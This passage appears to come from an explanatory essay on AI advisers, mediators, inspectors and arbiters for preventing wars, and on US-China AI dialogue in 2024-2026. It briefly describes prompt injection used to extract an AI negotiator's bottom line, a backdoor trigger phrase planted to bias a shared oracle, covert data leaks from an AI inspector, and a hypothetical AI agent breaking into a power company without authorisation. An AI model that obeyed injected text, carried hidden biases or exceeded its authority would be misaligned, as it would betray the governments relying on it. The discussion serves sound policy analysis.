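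The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to that competition and treats commitment problems as the more serious of his two main causes of war. Rapid progress could shift the balance of power within months, giving the weaker state little time to negotiate. If B had not noticed how quickly A was gaining strength, an accurate forecast from an honest oracle would give it a reason to attack sooner.

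An adviser would be more useful here for designing terms than for forecasting. A might give B some of the new technology, withdraw from a strategically important area, or limit how many of the new weapons it builds. If the two sides expect to divide the territory in proportion to their strength, B will get 100(1 − *p*) in five years, where *p* is A's chance of winning at that time. Waiting is then at least as good for B as fighting now if *p* is no higher than 70%. The adviser could look for the least burdensome set of limits that keeps *p* from exceeding 70%. B would still need a way to check that A was observing them.

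### Disputes that seem impossible to divide

An adviser could also look for compromises that negotiators had missed. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon observes that the rival candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, though this would have violated so many customs that probably nobody proposed it. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to divide construction contracts without fighting. States have also used money to divide or transfer territory, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

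Combining disputes can create a deal that neither dispute allows by itself. Suppose states A and B both claim an island and the fishing rights in a distant sea. A values the island at 70 and the fishing at 30, and B values them the other way round. Tossing a coin for each would give both states 50 on average, but giving A the island and B the fishing would give each 70. With two issues, diplomats would probably see this without help. With forty, there are more than a trillion ways to assign each issue to one side or the other, and an AI could search them much more thoroughly than diplomats could. But it would need to know what each state really wanted, and a state might exaggerate how much it cared about the fishing to get more for giving it up.

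Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. For example, two states that claim the same island might both prefer a coin toss to a war, but the loser of the toss may prefer a war to accepting the result. An AI adviser can propose the toss and prove that the coin is fair, but the loser can still refuse to give up the island.

### Mediators, inspectors and arbiters

People sometimes use "AI mediator" as a general term for AI proposed for any of these tasks. The system would remain an adviser in only some of them.

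| Role | What the system produces | Who acts on it | Still an adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Proposed terms | Governments, which may refuse them | Yes |
| Inspector | A finding on whether a state has kept the terms | Governments, which choose how to respond | Yes |
| Arbiter without powers | A ruling on a dispute | Governments, if they comply | Yes |
| Arbiter with powers | A ruling, which it then enforces | The system itself | No |

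A state may refuse to let foreign experts into a weapons factory because they will remember what they see. An AI inspector could instead examine the factory's records inside the country, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then have its memory erased. Both governments would first need to be confident that the AI had no hidden way to send out other information and that the factory had given it genuine records.

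How good the inspector has to be depends on what happens to a cheat. Suppose breaking the treaty gains a state 30 if nobody notices and costs it 50 if the inspector finds out and the other side responds. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating pays only when

(1 − *d*) · 30 − *d* · 50 > 0,

which means when *d* is below 37.5%. An inspector that caught slightly more than a third of violations would therefore be enough. But even certain detection won't deter a state that expects to outgrow the penalty, so the inspector's findings are useful only as long as somebody is able and willing to act on them.

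An AI arbiter with powers of enforcement could supply the higher authority that Fearon says states lack. It might control a large deposit from each state, or be able to shut down their AI data centres. But it would then be an agent with power over both governments, and a mistake or a hidden goal could do far more harm than bad advice. As a compromise, officials in another country could hold the deposits, and the AI would only advise them on whether a state had broken the treaty. The officials could refuse to act on a finding they thought was wrong, but one of the states could also bribe or threaten them to influence that decision.

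### What experiments on mediation have found

The best-known experiment on AI mediation appeared in *Science* in 2024. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups of British people find common ground on political questions. It worked as follows:

1. Each member of the group wrote down an opinion.
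2. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose one with broad support.
4. The members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This advantage is modest, but an AI could mediate for far more people at once.

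The task was much easier than mediating between states. The participants had no military secrets and little reason to lie about their views. They only had to endorse a paragraph, and no one would lose territory if someone later changed their mind. The experiment therefore supports using AI to draft language that both sides can accept, which is part of diplomacy. It didn't test whether AI can help when states hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

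Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues studied bargaining more directly in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators generally did better, as research on human negotiation would suggest. Some participants also used prompt injection, writing messages that tricked the other side's model into following their instructions. A government that let an AI negotiate for it could lose a great deal this way. In the territorial dispute, if B tricked A's model into revealing that A would accept 50, B would have no reason to offer 60. An adviser that speaks only to its own government's diplomats is less vulnerable, because the diplomats can decide which of the other side's messages it sees and how to reply.

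A model that drafts good compromises when asked to mediate may not suggest them when it advises one side. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. A government that wanted a settlement might need to ask explicitly for offers its rival could accept. A useful next test would be to give experienced diplomats confidential instructions, let some of them use an AI mediator, and check whether it helped them reach agreements that both sides had reasons to keep.

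### An adviser that favours one country

A shared adviser must not favour either state, but current models treat countries differently, as the nuclear benchmark showed. Researchers have also tested models for country bias using the records of the UN Security Council, concentrating on its five permanent members. Models tended to favour the Western members and disfavour Russia. The pattern differed between models and could change with the task even within one model, so a state could not rule out bias by checking one kind of question.

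Even a small bias in the adviser's estimate could seriously disadvantage one side. If A's true chance of winning is 60% but the adviser estimates 69%, dividing the territory by that estimate gives B 31 instead of 40. B might accept, since this is still slightly better than war. B would then lose nearly all of its gain from peace because of the bias, without any visible failure.

The states could test whether an adviser favours one of them by swapping their names in a scenario and seeing whether the recommendation switches too. If the adviser recommended that Russia return a disputed island to Japan, it should recommend that Japan return the island to Russia when their positions are reversed. The test is less clear when the countries differ in other ways, such as their record of keeping treaties, because the governments might never agree on which differences the adviser should consider.

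States could still make some use of an adviser they only partly trusted, because it needs only to bring their estimates close enough for a deal. Suppose B originally put A's chance at 40%, hears an estimate of 60%, and thinks it equally likely that the estimate is right or that A has rigged the system. If B would return to 40% if it knew the system was rigged, its new estimate is 50%, and it will concede up to 60. If A fully accepts the 60% estimate, it will settle for 50 or more, so the two can reach a deal.

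### Building and governing a shared oracle

Training the AI adviser jointly could make rigging less likely. Engineers from both countries would agree on the data and the training program and watch the training together, and each country would take home a copy of the finished model. They could record the model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and compare fingerprints before important negotiations. Each government could then question its copy privately on its own computers.

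A fingerprint would show that both states had the same model, but not that the model was honest. Someone could have planted training data that taught it to favour one country whenever a particular phrase appeared, and inspectors might never try that phrase. Each state could limit this risk by also consulting its own oracle and having its analysts examine any question on which the two oracles disagreed sharply.

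Sharing an oracle would also reduce the lead either state could gain from having a better one. However, both would receive whatever dangerous knowledge it could produce, and two private copies would be very hard to control. The states could instead keep a single copy at a jointly guarded site and agree on who may ask it questions.

States could agree to publish every question before asking it. Other states could then object to a request for a new weapon before the oracle answered. But publishing questions would also reveal a government's worries. A government is unlikely to publish "How could an enemy disable our early-warning radar?", even though the answer might help it prevent a war.

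Another possible rule is to require nine-tenths of a governing council to approve each question. If A and B each appoint 10 of its 20 members, a question needs 18 votes, including at least eight from each side. Neither state could use the oracle against the other without the help of most of the other's delegates. The rule gives much less protection in a larger body. In a council of 100 countries with one vote each, 90 could approve a question that both of the strongest states opposed. A high threshold also makes it easy to block useful questions. In the 20-member council, any three members could block one.

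These restrictions would suit slow problems that threaten everyone, such as how to detect a new epidemic or test an AI model before release. They would work poorly in a military crisis, which might be over before the council voted. Starting with the easier problems may still help with the harder ones. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop about coordination between great powers, recommends early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes, to create precedents and institutions that states can use later.

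### The talks between the United States and China

Governments are still far from sharing an oracle. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024, but it produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More than two years then passed without another, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

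In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to keep their talks modest and exchange technical practices on risks they both face, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, rather than negotiate something like an arms-control treaty. They also recommended sending technical experts along with senior officials and leaving export controls out of the talks.

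In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI, but not American export controls. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Later that week, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

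The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words but gave it different names. According to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

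Shared testing methods would be a step towards a shared adviser, because the two countries would need an agreed way to judge whether a model was accurate and impartial. The incident channel addresses the problem of private information, where one government knows something the other doesn't. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without authorisation, the American government would want China to know that it hadn't ordered an attack.

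China would have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose it thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The United States would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but might also send a false one after 60% of deliberate attacks. When a warning arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident rises only from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the warning had to include computer records that an attacker could fake convincingly only 10% of the time, the chance would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. An AI adviser could help both sides examine such records quickly, but the governments would need to agree beforehand on which records to keep and share. As of mid-November, they hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*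 (2026).

The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit raises a commitment problem. It bans autonomous AI from "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide which actions count as major.

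Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that automation bias would be a risk in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. If states agreed on such limits, each would find it hard to tell whether the other was complying, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an officer considered it carefully or a program ordered it. An inspector would need records of how commanders make decisions, which are among the secrets a military is least willing to share.
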